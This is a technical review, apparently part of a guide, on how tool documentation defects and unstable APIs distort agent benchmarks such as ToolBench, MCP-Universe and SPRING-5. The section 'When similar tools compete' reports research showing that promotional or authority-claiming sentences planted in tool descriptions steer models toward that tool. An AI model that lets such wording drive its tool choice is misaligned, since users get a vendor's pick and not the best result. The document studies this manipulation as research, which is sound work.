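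A score of 3 for purpose requires only a basic explanation, even if it lacks detail about behavior or output. This is a modest standard, but a single model's score can decide borderline cases. For example, an Airbnb search tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of 2.7, so it counted among the 56% of tools with an unclear purpose.

The overall defect rate is so high mostly because a tool has to pass every check. Of the 856 tools, 44% passed the check for a clear purpose, 10.4% also passed the one for usage guidelines, and 7.5% passed those two and the one for limitations. Only 2.9% also passed the checks for parameter explanations and examples, so the defect rate was 97.1%. If a clear purpose had been the only requirement, the rate would have been 56%.

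Not everyone would agree with all the rubric's requirements. The most common defect was failing to state a tool's limitations, yet only two of the 15 additional sources recommended stating them. The rubric also requires at least three or four sentences, which seems excessive for a tool that returns the current time. But some of the low-scoring descriptions are clearly inadequate. The whole description of PayPal's invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", which leaves unclear whether the customer receives anything.

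To check the scores, Hasan and colleagues measured how well the three models agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.90 for parameter explanations and between 0.76 and 0.85 for most other parts, but 0.62 for examples. This is good evidence that the models applied the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show that experienced developers would give the same scores or that a low-scoring description would make an agent fail.

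The study is relevant to benchmarks because its 103 servers came from four earlier papers that evaluated agents on MCP tools, including the paper that introduced MCP-Universe. Before any rewriting, the median MCP-Universe tool scored 2 for purpose and 1, the minimum, for usage guidelines, limitations, parameter explanations and examples. Companies' official servers didn't score significantly better than volunteers' servers, so a builder can't avoid poor documentation by choosing well-known providers.

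### Comparing descriptions with code

A rubric applied only to the text cannot detect a description that is clear, detailed and false. Wang and colleagues looked for such descriptions by giving GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, both the descriptions and the code behind them and asking it to list any problems. The model assigned each new problem to an existing category or created a new one, and the researchers mapped the results onto 18 kinds of defect. Besides the 3,449 parameters with the wrong meaning, the defects included 931 cases of undeclared behavior and 572 of behavior that was in the description but not in the code.

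These are the most worrying defects reported in any of the studies, but the counts are uncertain. Wang and colleagues don't report that anyone checked the model's labels, and a small model can misread code. They also sometimes count servers, sometimes tools and sometimes "cases", so it is unclear what total each count should be compared with. The servers date from March 2025, only months after MCP appeared, and developers may have improved their descriptions since.

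The most common defect they found was repeated tool names, with 7,894 cases, or about 73% of the collection. They blamed generic names such as `read_file`. These names are mostly a problem when servers are combined. A file server with one `read_file` tool is usable on its own, but the name becomes a defect when a benchmark puts two such servers into the same catalogue without labelling them.

The results also confirm that the measured rate of flaws depends heavily on the standard used. Wang and colleagues counted 4,555 missing or confusing explanations of when to use a tool, which is about 42% of the collection if each belongs to a different server. Hasan and colleagues found a rate of 89.3% for usage guidelines. The samples differ, but much of this gap is probably due to what each team asked its models to look for.

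Calling the tools is a more direct way to check their documentation. Guo and colleagues had an agent call the APIs in StableToolBench, a later version of ToolBench, and compare the server's responses with the schemas. Some schemas omitted required parameters, listed parameters that the server didn't accept, or gave the wrong types. A model that followed these schemas exactly would get an error. Such mistakes can also make a schema contradict a benchmark's answer key.

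### Auditing the Walk Score API by hand

Prevalence figures don't show a builder which tools in a particular benchmark need work. The Walk Score API, which rates how walkable an address is, is good to practice on because it is small and its marketplace listing has an obvious mistake. It is one of the ToolBench APIs that Guo and colleagues studied, and they reproduced parts of the listing.

The listing's description is just "Get Walk Score", which repeats the name. A user who asks whether a neighborhood is good for cycling needs this tool, but the model would have to infer that from a parameter called `bike`. The description also omits that the service covers only the United States and Canada, which Walk Score mentions on its site.

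The obvious mistake is in the optional `format` parameter, whose description reads "Type of result to return: (movie, series, episode)". Guo and colleagues attribute the text to an unrelated movie API without naming it. The likely source is the OMDb API, a movie database whose `type` parameter has the same description and three values. According to Walk Score, the real choices are XML and JSON, with XML as the default. A model that follows the listing might send "movie". The provider's documentation doesn't cover what would happen then, so an auditor has to test it.

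The API requires latitude, longitude and address, but most users would give only an address. The model then needs a second tool that converts addresses to coordinates, or has to produce the coordinates from its training data. If the catalogue has no such tool, a task that supplies only an address may not be solvable. The API key is also required, and the benchmark's software should add it to each call so that the model doesn't have to make one up.

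The provider's own documentation isn't fully reliable either. It describes scores as available for "any location" but then limits the service to two countries. The sample response includes transit and bike scores, but the list of response fields omits them. The sample request contains `1119%8th` where it should have `1119%208th`, since a space in a URL is encoded as `%20`.

Encoding also shows the risk of letting a model repair the documentation. The rewriting model that Guo and colleagues trained was given only the schema and the original description. It correctly inferred that `format` should accept JSON, but it also wrote that the address must not be URL-encoded. The provider asks for an encoded address, and Walk Score's sample code encodes it before making the call. Both instructions could be right, because the benchmark's software may encode addresses automatically. In that case, a model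 that also encodes them would turn each space into `%2520`, and the server might not recognize the address. Finding out which instruction the model needs requires reading the software's code or making a test call.

The model's version has other weaknesses. It allows any latitude from -90 to 90 and any longitude from -180 to 180, limits that are correct for coordinates in general but would let through an address in London. It also accepts only JSON or an empty value for `format`, although XML is a documented option. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes invents constraints and that they haven't measured how often. A builder who uses a model for repairs therefore has to check the repairs too.

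Finally, the auditor should check the API's responses. A web server normally signals success with the code 200, but Walk Score also returns 200 when the API key is invalid or the daily quota has run out. The outcome is in a separate `status` field, where 1 means success, 2 means the score isn't ready, 40 means the key is invalid, and 41 means the quota has run out. The service also moves each location to the nearest point on a grid with cells about 500 feet wide, so two neighboring addresses can get the same score.

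A corrected listing might look like this:

```text
Name: get_walk_score

This tool returns the Walk Score of one address in the United States or Canada, with its Transit Score and Bike Score on request. It does not return directions or traffic data.

address  Required. Plain text, such as 1119 8th Ave S, Seattle, WA.
lat, lon Required. Coordinates of the same address in decimal degrees.
         Use geocode_address if the user has not given them.
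transit  Optional. Set to 1 to include the Transit Score, if available.
bike     Optional. Set to 1 to include the Bike Score.

Returns JSON. If status is 1, the score is in walkscore. If status is
2, the score is not ready yet. Any other status is an error.
```

This version assumes that the benchmark's software encodes the address, adds the key and always requests JSON, so it leaves out `format`. It also assumes that the catalogue contains a tool called `geocode_address`. The builder would have to confirm each of these assumptions before using the text.

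### A checklist for each tool

An auditor needs the exact text that the model will see, the provider's documentation or the code, and working access to the API.

1. Read only the model's text and write down what the tool does, when to use it and when to choose another tool. Compare the notes with the provider's documentation.
2. Compare the tool with the rest of the catalogue. Rename tools that share a name, and explain the difference between tools with similar purposes.
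3. For each parameter, look for its meaning, type, format, limits and default value. Leave out each required parameter in turn to see whether the API really needs it.
4. Look for parameters that must appear together or exclude each other, and test one wrong combination.
5. Find the source of every ID, code or coordinate that a user wouldn't know. If no tool supplies it, add one or put the value in the request.
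6. Make a normal call and compare the response with the description, including units, time zones and the maximum number of results.
7. Ask for something that doesn't exist and send one invalid value. Record whether the API returns an error, an empty result or a believable wrong answer.
8. If the tool changes anything, list every change, including messages to other people, and find out whether a later call can undo it.
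9. Mark each defect as missing, ambiguous or false. Deal first with rules that a competent developer wouldn't guess and mistakes that produce no error.
10. Ask a second person to audit a sample without seeing the first results, and report how often the two agree. If a model did the first audit, include tools that it passed as well as tools that it flagged.
11. Save the original text, the corrected text and the date of the test calls, and publish which version the tested models saw.

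## Measuring how much documentation changes the score

A builder who has both the original and the corrected documentation can measure how much the corrections change the score by running the same model on the same tasks with each version. The backend, the evaluator, the rest of the prompt and the limit on calls stay the same. Any difference beyond the noise floor, which is how far a score moves between repeated runs when nothing has changed, then comes from the documentation.

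An experiment meant to test the wording of documentation can easily test something else too. For example, adding a missing parameter to a schema lets the model make calls it could not make before. Both Guo et al. and Huang avoided this by keeping each tool's parameters fixed while they changed the descriptions. Researchers also measure different outcomes, such as whether the model picks a given tool, whether it completes the task or how many calls it needs. The same edit can have a large effect on one of these and almost none on another.

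### Removing information

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 212 ToolBench test requests whose APIs all still worked. The researchers had GPT-4o fill gaps in the documentation, using the original text and sample responses, and then removed parts of the completed documentation. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model completed.

| Model | Full documentation | No parameter descriptions | No API descriptions | No descriptions |
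|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2 | 57.1 | 61.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 46.3 |

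Removing every description lowered scores by only 2.5 to 6.3 points, a surprisingly small drop. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models inferred what the tools did from the names of the tools and their parameters. For eight of the nine models, scores fell more without the parameter descriptions than without the descriptions of what the APIs do. This makes sense, because a model can infer a tool's purpose from a name like `get_weather`, but not the date format it requires.

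Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better without the API descriptions, and Qwen2.5 72B did better with no descriptions at all than with only the parameter descriptions missing. Each request counts for about half a point, so these gains amount to three or four requests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer test, *ToolRobustBench* (2026), found a similar pattern. The seven models it tested scored 0.918 on average when the researchers disturbed the tool interface, and 0.455 when they corrupted or cut the data that tools returned.

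Lu and colleagues, who had catalogued the documentation in 14 datasets, ran a more detailed version of the experiment on WorkBench, which simulates an office. They changed one of their 17 kinds of information at a time, removing it if the documentation included it and adding it if not. On average, a single change raised or lowered the success rate by 6.34 points. With GPT-4o, adding the conditions for calling a tool raised the success rate in all three kinds of office work they reported, by 0.75 to 11.25 points. Marking which parameters were required raised it by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.6 in email management.

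Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the data-analysis tasks. For 12 of the 17 kinds of information, the same change helped at least one model and hurt at least one other. For example, removing the labels on optional parameters hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7.5 points. They conclude that no fixed documentation suits every agent.

The count of 12 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the changes had no real effect and each model's score moved up or down at random, all three scores would move in the same direction a quarter of the time, so about 13 of the 17 changes would still appear to affect models differently. The 6.34-point average has a similar problem because it ignores direction, so random movements add to it instead of canceling out. Some individual effects are large enough that they may well be real, but confirming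 them would take repeated runs.

Wang and colleagues, who had looked for defects in 10,831 MCP servers, measured tool selection instead of task success. For ten types of server, they had a model write descriptions that were good or poor in one respect, while the code stayed the same. They then gave GPT-4o mini 1,000 requests, with the tools' names replaced by random identifiers so that it had to rely on the descriptions. A clear account of what the tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate by 11.6 points, from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accurate descriptions raised it by 8.8 points, complete ones by 5.9 and concise ones by 1.5.

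The benefit depended on how detailed the request was. For very short requests, such as "Read file", describing the tool's purpose clearly added 14.2 points, while making the description complete added only 3.6. For requests that gave a full path and a reason, completeness added 8.3. A benchmark with unusually detailed requests could therefore make vague descriptions look less harmful than they are. But these results come from one small model and cover only tool selection, the first step in using a tool.

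### Planting one defect at a time

Averages like these include information that a model can guess without documentation. Huang built SPRING-5, published in November 2026, to isolate the information that a model can't guess. Its 344 tasks cover 20 tools, each with one planted defect, a simulated backend that always behaves the same way, and two versions of its documentation. The degraded version hides or obscures one rule, and the honest version explains it. Nine defects concern what the output means, five concern parameters that depend on each other, four concern the format of a value, and two concern usage limits.

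Huang scores the agent mainly by cost. Every task has an ideal number of calls, which is what a solver who knew the rule would need, and a budget of 25. A correct answer costs the calls that the agent made, while a wrong answer costs the full 25, however few calls led to it. The cost index is the ratio of the two totals:

```text
cost index = calls charged / ideal calls
```

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks that each need one call. It solves two with one call each and a third with three calls, but answers the fourth wrongly after one call. The wrong answer counts as 25 calls, so the total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 25 = 30. Dividing by the ideal total of 4 gives an index of 7.5, compared with 1 for a perfect agent.

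The index adds 25 for each wrong answer so that an agent can't look efficient by giving up early. As a result, the index mostly reflects wrong answers, which Huang acknowledges, reporting that these penalties make up 93–97% of every total. Among tasks that all the tested methods solved, the agent needed 1.43 calls per correct answer with the degraded documentation and 1.02 with the honest version. In one typical run with GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, the full index was 13.35 with the degraded documentation and 1.20 with the honest version.

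So one missing rule can ruin a capable agent's results if the rule is hard to guess. Huang kept only 20 of 100 candidate defects, partly to select for rules that are hard to guess, so the figures don't estimate the damage from a typical defect. A change to documentation that someone else wrote is more informative about that.

Huang made such a change to τ-bench's shop. With the original text, the agent made the ideal number of calls for all seven tools tested. Huang then deleted clarifications that the benchmark's maintainers had written, and only one deletion mattered. Removing the warning about the "#" in order numbers, along with its example, raised the cost index for order lookups to 17.4. Most of that increase probably comes from wrong answers. If each lookup needed one call and every correct answer used just one, an index of 17.4 would mean that about two thirds of the answers were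 wrong.

Many of the failures on SPRING-5 would be hard to notice from the record of calls. Luna gave 1,597 wrong answers in 2,644 sessions with the degraded documentation, and 54% of those answers involved no rejected call, refusal or retry. The agent made what looked like a normal call, received a plausible result, misread it and reported it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model that Huang ran at medium effort, gave wrong answers at a far lower rate, but half of them also involved no rejected call, refusal or retry.

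A benchmark with a correct answer key would catch these mistakes, but its builder might blame the model instead of the misleading documentation. If the builder based the key on the same documentation, the evaluator could mark the mistakes as correct.

### Rewriting the descriptions

Removing information shows what the existing documentation contributes, but not how much better a benchmark's documentation could be. Hasan and colleagues investigated this on MCP-Universe's 231 tasks by having a model rewrite every tool's description to cover the parts of their rubric, such as purpose, guidelines and limitations.

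| Model | Success with original text | Success with rewritten text | Average steps with original text | Average steps with rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. The effect varied greatly by subject. Qwen3-Coder's success on finance tasks rose by 32.5 points, while GLM-4.5's success on web searches fell by 9.1. Of the 24 combinations of model and subject, 13 improved and four got worse. One couldn't run, and the rest didn't change.

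Only the Qwen3-Next comparison is properly controlled. To save money, Hasan and colleagues took the other three models' original scores and step counts from the MCP-Universe paper and ran only the rewritten descriptions themselves. They also replaced the web-search server because the original allowed too few free searches. These differences in setup could explain part of those models' gains and extra steps. The team ran both versions on Qwen3-Next, though its smaller context window required shorter rewritten descriptions. Its success rate rose by 5.6 points and its average step count fell by about a quarter. The evidence that better descriptions help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make agents take more steps.

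Adding more text sometimes lowered the score. On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original text, 57.5% with the full rewrite, and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. The guidelines for the Yahoo Finance tool included a useful warning to set the end date one day later than expected, while the limitations section included a confusing remark about a contradiction in the documentation. The full rewrite worked best on location tasks, so the finance result doesn't show that short descriptions are better in general. Each subject also has few tasks, and the 10-point difference in finance is only four tasks.

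Guo and colleagues took a different approach with Trace-Free+, the rewriting model that added an unsupported rule about URL encoding to its description of the Walk Score API. They first used records of an agent's successes and failures on about 1,000 tools to write better descriptions. They then trained a small model to produce such descriptions, gradually withholding the records until it needed only the original description and schema. In the main test, GPT-4.1 used tools that were not in the rewriting model's training data.

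On StableToolBench requests that need several steps, GPT-4.1 completed 33.5% with the original descriptions, 41.5% with descriptions that a model had simply been prompted to improve, and 44.6% with those from Trace-Free+. On single-step requests, it scored 59.2% with the original text, 61.6% with the prompted rewrite and 60.7% with Trace-Free+. Descriptions probably matter more in longer tasks because one misunderstanding can make the whole sequence fail. Guo and colleagues kept early mistakes from affecting later steps by always running the correct API, whichever one the model had picked, so these figures don't show how often GPT-4.1 would have finished the tasks on its own.

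Gains on other benchmarks varied widely. On RestBench's requests for a film database, the completion rate rose from 49.5% to 74.9%. On the second version of BFCL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained at most 2.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most 1.4. Gemini already scored about 85% on the user-contributed part, which left little room for better descriptions to help.

Rewriting documentation can also lower scores. EASYTOOL, a method that another team published in 2025, compresses documentation into short instructions with a standard layout. Guo and colleagues found that it lowered scores on StableToolBench compared with the original text, which they attribute to prompts designed for older models. That can't fully explain the result, because EASYTOOL raised scores on both parts of RestBench with the same GPT-4.1 agent. The compression may have removed details that StableToolBench's tasks needed, but the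 results don't establish this.

On SPRING-5, Huang's version of EASYTOOL closed 1% of the gap between the degraded documentation's cost index and the ideal, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model that read records of the agent's attempts at practice tasks closed 33%, and one that was also told which answers were correct closed 58%. EASYTOOL uses only the existing documentation, so it can't recover a rule that the documentation leaves out.

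Trace-Free+ also works from the existing documentation, yet it helped considerably on ordinary APIs. A well-trained model can infer many things that ordinary documentation leaves out, such as the usual range for latitude, but it can't infer the rules that Huang deliberately planted. A model can therefore clarify a vague description, but the builder has to find undocumented rules in another source.

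Lu and colleagues also used failed attempts, and adapted the documentation of 74 tools from WorkBench and API-Bank for each agent. On average, the success rate nearly doubled compared with the original documentation. This is a good result for improving a particular agent but less useful for comparing models, because each agent would get documentation adjusted to its own mistakes.

Improving one tool's description can also draw calls away from the right tool. On SPRING-5, a rewriting model added a correct note to a search tool's description that the user must be authorized for the region. When the catalogue also included a tool for checking capabilities, the agent sometimes called that one instead. This happened in at most 11 of about 400 calls per run, and never with the degraded or honest text. In a separate test on BFCL, the model chose the right function 87.5% of the time for one group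 of queries after a rewrite, down from 100%. A builder who repairs a description should therefore test it both alone and alongside the other tools.

### When similar tools compete

Documentation has the largest effects when two or more tools can do the same job. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 single-function tasks from BFCL and gave the model two copies of each function, identical except for an edit to one description. They ran every task with the copies in both orders because models tend to favor the first tool listed. When neither description was edited, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of tasks and the second in 13.6%.

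One edit added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of tasks and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B. Other edits worked on only some models. Adding that Google had developed the tool raised GPT-4.1's use of it by 43% relative to the original copy but made no difference to Qwen2.5 7B. The published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, extended the comparison to 17 models.

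Editing a tool's description can thus make a model choose it far more often without making the model any better at its task. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of tasks when the copies had identical descriptions and in 78.9% when one had the boastful description.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with real MCP servers. They formed ten groups of five servers, with every server in a group serving the same function, and improved the description of one server per group. GPT-4o mini chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Their edits added useful information, so this preference is more reasonable than one based on promotional wording. But the other servers could also do the job, so the 72% isn't evidence that users would get better results.

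These preferences can distort a benchmark whose answer key names one tool when several would work. An evaluator that matches names then favors models that prefer the tool in the key. Checking the result instead avoids this bias, provided that the tools are equivalent. When a search program narrows the catalogue first, the wording of the documentation also affects which tools the model sees. *Tools Are Under-Documented* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding structured information to documentation substantially improved this search step.

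### Whether documentation changes the ranking

Documentation can change a benchmark's scores without changing how it ranks models. For example, if a change in documentation adds ten points to every model's score, the order stays the same. The order changes only if the documentation affects some models more than others, and by enough to close the gap between their scores.

Let D be model A's score minus model B's score with a given version of the documentation. The ranking reverses when D changes sign. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses the same difference to study the wording of questions. It tested six open models on five wordings of each question and measured the range of D for every pair of models. On questions about molecules, the median range was 17 points when the models had to call a tool, but 2 points when the prompt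 already contained the tool's answer. The tool was always right, so most of the instability came from models calling it more often under some wordings than others.

When they used a second description of the tools, they no longer detected more instability than in models that reasoned without tools. Tool documentation can therefore affect how stable a comparison is, at least for small and medium-sized open models on these questions. The experiment mainly varied the questions, though, so it doesn't show that a change in documentation alone reverses a ranking.

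In two of the studies above, models appear to change rank when the documentation changes. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was third with full documentation and fifth with no descriptions, but in fifth it was only 0.4 points behind third place, less than one request out of 212. In the results from Hasan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 moved from third to first with the rewritten text. However, the original scores for the top three models came from another team's runs, and GLM-4.5 couldn't run the repository tasks with the new text. Judging by the separate results for the other 198 tasks, GPT-4.1 was ahead of GLM-4.5 by only about three tasks.

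The best evidence concerns the schema. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) presented the same set of actions through up to 32 schemas. For example, they merged all the tools in one area into a single tool whose first argument names the action, or required the agent to look up a reference before making a call. Software translated every call back into the original action, so the 2,748 tasks and their correct results stayed the same.

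Across eleven models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema. Merging the tools lowered success rates by a median of 19 points among the nine open models. Putting the merged tool's arguments inside a nested object lowered the success rate of each of these models by between 19 and 73 points. The success rates of two newer closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points across 13 schemas. These two had the most trouble with schemas that produced a large catalogue, whereas most of the open models had more trouble when one action required several calls.

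With differences that large, a builder could almost certainly reorder some models by choosing a different schema. However, some of the schemas are unusual, and a few make the agent do more work for the same result. These differences show how far interface design can move a score, but not how much adding a missing date format would change a ranking.

The studies show that documentation changes scores, that the effect depends on the task, and that some changes to the interface affect models very differently. None of them shows that an ordinary repair reverses the order of leading current models on a major benchmark. Testing this would require running each model several times with both the original and the corrected text. The quantity to report is the difference between the models' gains:

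```text
(A with corrected text - A with original text)
- (B with corrected text - B with original text)
```

Testing whether documentation changes the gap between two models takes more data than comparing two scores, because it combines the uncertainty of four. With 212 tasks, success rates near 60% and independent results, the 95% margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 13 points. Using the same tasks throughout reduces the margin, but a study of this size could still easily miss a change of a few points. Until someone runs a larger test, a narrow lead on a benchmark with poor documentation is weak evidence that one model is better at using tools.

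### Whether to keep or repair poor documentation

Some researchers argue that benchmarks should keep poor documentation because agents will encounter it in real use. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) has three environments with deliberately underspecified tools. Agents can improve the documentation by observing what happens when they call the tools. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) replaces tool names with codes such as `fn_efc8` and provides no plain descriptions, so the agent has to try the tools. A call with the wrong parameter names returns an error that lists the right ones.

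There are good reasons to leave a benchmark's documentation unrepaired. Real documentation often has defects, so a benchmark with perfect text would test models under unusually easy conditions. Coping with poor documentation is also a real ability. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost 2.5 points without any descriptions, while most of the other models lost about twice as much. If that difference is real, it matters to a company connecting its agent to unfamiliar servers, and repairing the documentation would hide it.

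One argument for repairing defective documentation is that it makes failures hard to interpret. A model may fail because it can't plan, because it didn't investigate an ambiguity, or because nobody could have known the rule, and its developer can't tell from the score which of these to fix. Another is that the agent's owner can often improve the documentation. Hasan and colleagues point out that users of MCP servers can replace the descriptions their agents see without changing the servers, so a score on the original text may underestimate what a careful company would achieve.

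A model used to repair documentation may invent rules, and its style may suit some of the tested models better than others. Longer documentation also takes more compute to process. A builder who keeps improving the documentation until a favorite model does well has fitted the benchmark to that model. People could avoid most of these problems by writing the corrections themselves, using the provider's documentation and test calls, before they see any model's results, though this takes more work.

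A defect can stay in a benchmark only if the task is still solvable, and a clue may not be enough to make it so. Two SPRING-5 tools are identical except that one rejects a bad call with a message naming a way forward, and the other gives no such hint. Luna's cost index was 11.6 with the hint and 25.0 without it, which is what an agent would score by failing every task that needed one call. Luna often failed even with the hint, but a better agent could have used it. Rejecting a call without a hint lowers every model's score and reveals little about their abilities.

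Silent defects need particular care. If a tool returns a price in cents but the documentation says dollars, a careful agent might notice the error when a sandwich appears to cost 850 dollars, but it would have no reason to doubt a price that looked plausible. The builder should correct the documentation or give the agent a way to check the unit, such as a second tool that returns the same price with its unit.

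When an agent can discover a defect in the documentation, the choice to fix or keep it depends on what the benchmark claims to measure, as with the vague date parameter in the Yahoo Finance tool. A builder who keeps the original text to test how agents cope with defects must also allow enough calls for exploration. An evaluator that accepts only one call and never runs it can't test this, because the agent gets no feedback.

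Where possible, benchmark builders should run both versions on the same tasks and publish both scores. The score on the repaired text shows how well a model uses properly documented tools, and the drop on the original text shows how much it depends on that documentation. Liu and colleagues make a similar recommendation for schemas, which is to report results from a small set of equivalent versions. If running every task twice is impractical, testing both versions on a random sample would at least show whether the documentation has a large effect.

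## Making sure the APIs work and keep working

Comparing two versions of the documentation, or two models, is fair only if the APIs behave the same way in both runs. Live services often don't, because providers close them, change their parameters or start requiring a subscription. These changes make the benchmark harder even though nobody has edited its tasks.

Small changes in availability matter when a task needs several APIs. If a task needs four APIs and each works 98% of the time, independently of the others, all four will work in about 92% of attempts (0.98⁴). If each API's availability falls to 90%, all four will work in about 66% of attempts. A model tested after that decline could score far below an equally good model tested before it.

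### How ToolBench stopped working

ToolBench, which took its APIs from the RapidAPI marketplace, is the best-documented example. In early 2024, months after ToolBench's release, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) checked all 16,464 of its APIs for *StableToolBench*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each API, then sorted the responses by keywords.

| Result of the call | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
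| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Error in processing ToolBench's local documentation | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection, including timeouts and rate limits | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorized | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Problem with a parameter | 591 | 3.6% |
| API not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other | 248 | 1.5% |

The 44.4% success rate understates how well the services worked. The largest group of failures came from how ToolBench's own software handled its copy of the documentation, a problem StableToolBench later fixed. Excluding those failures, about 60% of the calls worked. Some of the parameter problems may also have been GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes, and rate limits usually clear with time. But anyone who ran ToolBench as it stood would have hit all of these failures.

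The team also couldn't reproduce ToolBench's published pass rates. On one group of 200 requests, ToolLLaMA, the model Qin and colleagues had trained, originally passed 57% when it could back up after a failure and try another path, but 34% in the new runs. When it had to follow a single path, its pass rate fell from 25% to 15%. GPT-3.5's pass rates fell less, from 54.5% to 53.2% with backtracking and from 41.5% to 35.2% without.

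Outages may not explain all of these drops, because ToolBench's evaluator was a language model whose verdicts varied. In three runs of GPT-3.5 with backtracking, the pass rate ranged from 46.5% to 55%. GPT-3.5's 1.3-point drop is therefore well within the noise, but ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop is much too large to be noise.

To isolate the effect of outages, the team disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the tools that still worked. (In ToolBench, a tool is a group of related APIs.) Any call to a disabled tool returned a message that the API had produced no useful information. Scores fell considerably as the team disabled more tools, even with a more reliable evaluator.

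### Cache, live call, simulation

The StableToolBench team's repair was a virtual server that stands between the model and the APIs. It handles each call in up to four steps:

1. It looks in a cache for a stored response to the same API with the same arguments, and returns that response if there is one.
2. If there isn't, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the API's documentation and up to five earlier calls as examples.
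4. It stores the new response, real or simulated, so that the same call will get the same response next time.

With this server in place, the team repeated the test with disabled tools, this time on all six groups of requests. Even with half of the tools disabled, the score for each of the eight combinations of model and search method changed by at most 1.9 points. This is a good result for repeatability, but it isn't evidence that the responses were right. Calls to a disabled tool went to the simulator, which nearly always produces something usable, so one would expect stable scores even if the responses were wrong.

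The cache held 164,980 responses. It covered about 97% of the calls from the models and methods that Qin and colleagues originally tested, and 76% to 91% of the calls from newer GPT models. Coverage could be much lower for a model that the team had never run. An earlier version of the cache had 92% of the entries but covered only about 35% of calls. Most of the later hits therefore came from the last 8%, probably because the team had just run the same models on the same requests.

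Caching also creates problems. "Paris" and "Paris, France" count as different arguments, so one can get a real response and the other a simulated one. A simulated response stays in the cache even if the real API starts working again. Cached responses also don't reflect an agent's earlier actions. If an agent lists a customer's bookings, cancels one and lists them again, the second list will still include the cancelled booking. Caching therefore works best for lookups such as exchange rates on a past date.

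The team checked the simulator in two ways. Three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and couldn't reliably tell which were real. A reviewer also judged 50 simulated responses against the documentation and found 90% of them reasonable. Both checks measure plausibility, which the team considered sufficient. They argued that a simulated weather service only needs to return a reasonable temperature. That's enough to test whether the model can request the weather, but not to check its final answer against the actual temperature.

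A more serious weakness is how this simulator handles mistakes. It is instructed to leave the error field empty, provide practical content, and ignore example responses that are empty or useless. A model that requests a hotel room for February 30 might therefore get a list of hotels. The simulator in *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle errors in tool calls, has similar instructions but must return an explicit error message when the input is wrong.

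The simulator can also change, since OpenAI may update or withdraw the model behind it. When the team tried two versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, each at two randomness settings, the score of one model being tested ranged from 73.2% to 77.3%. The team wanted to replace GPT-4 Turbo with an open model that would stay the same, but in early 2024 they thought none was good enough.

### Training a model to imitate APIs

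A year later, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an open model for this job in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*. They collected the current APIs from RapidAPI, had language models write 200 calls for each available one, and recorded the responses. They kept about 10,000 failed calls with missing or incorrect parameters so that the simulator would learn to reject bad requests. The final collection had 95,872 pairs of requests and responses from about 7,500 APIs, including some pairs that GPT-4o made up from real examples. The team used it to train MirrorAPI, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5.

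The MirrorAPI paper compared the simulator's responses with those of real APIs using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Test calls | GPT-4o as simulator | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to APIs in the training data | 10.0 to 14.8 | 74.2 to 86.3 |
| Successful calls to new APIs | 13.4 | 35.6 |
| Failed calls to new APIs | 10.7 | 89.9 |

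MirrorAPI is very good at imitating APIs it has seen, but much worse at imitating new ones. It probably scores high on failed calls to new APIs because many error messages use standard wording. BLEU is also a rough measure of how good an imitation is. If a response has the right layout but the wrong price, BLEU will barely fall, though the model's final answer will be wrong. BLEU can also be low when the imitation is good. For example, an API that returns random cat facts will rarely match even its own earlier response.

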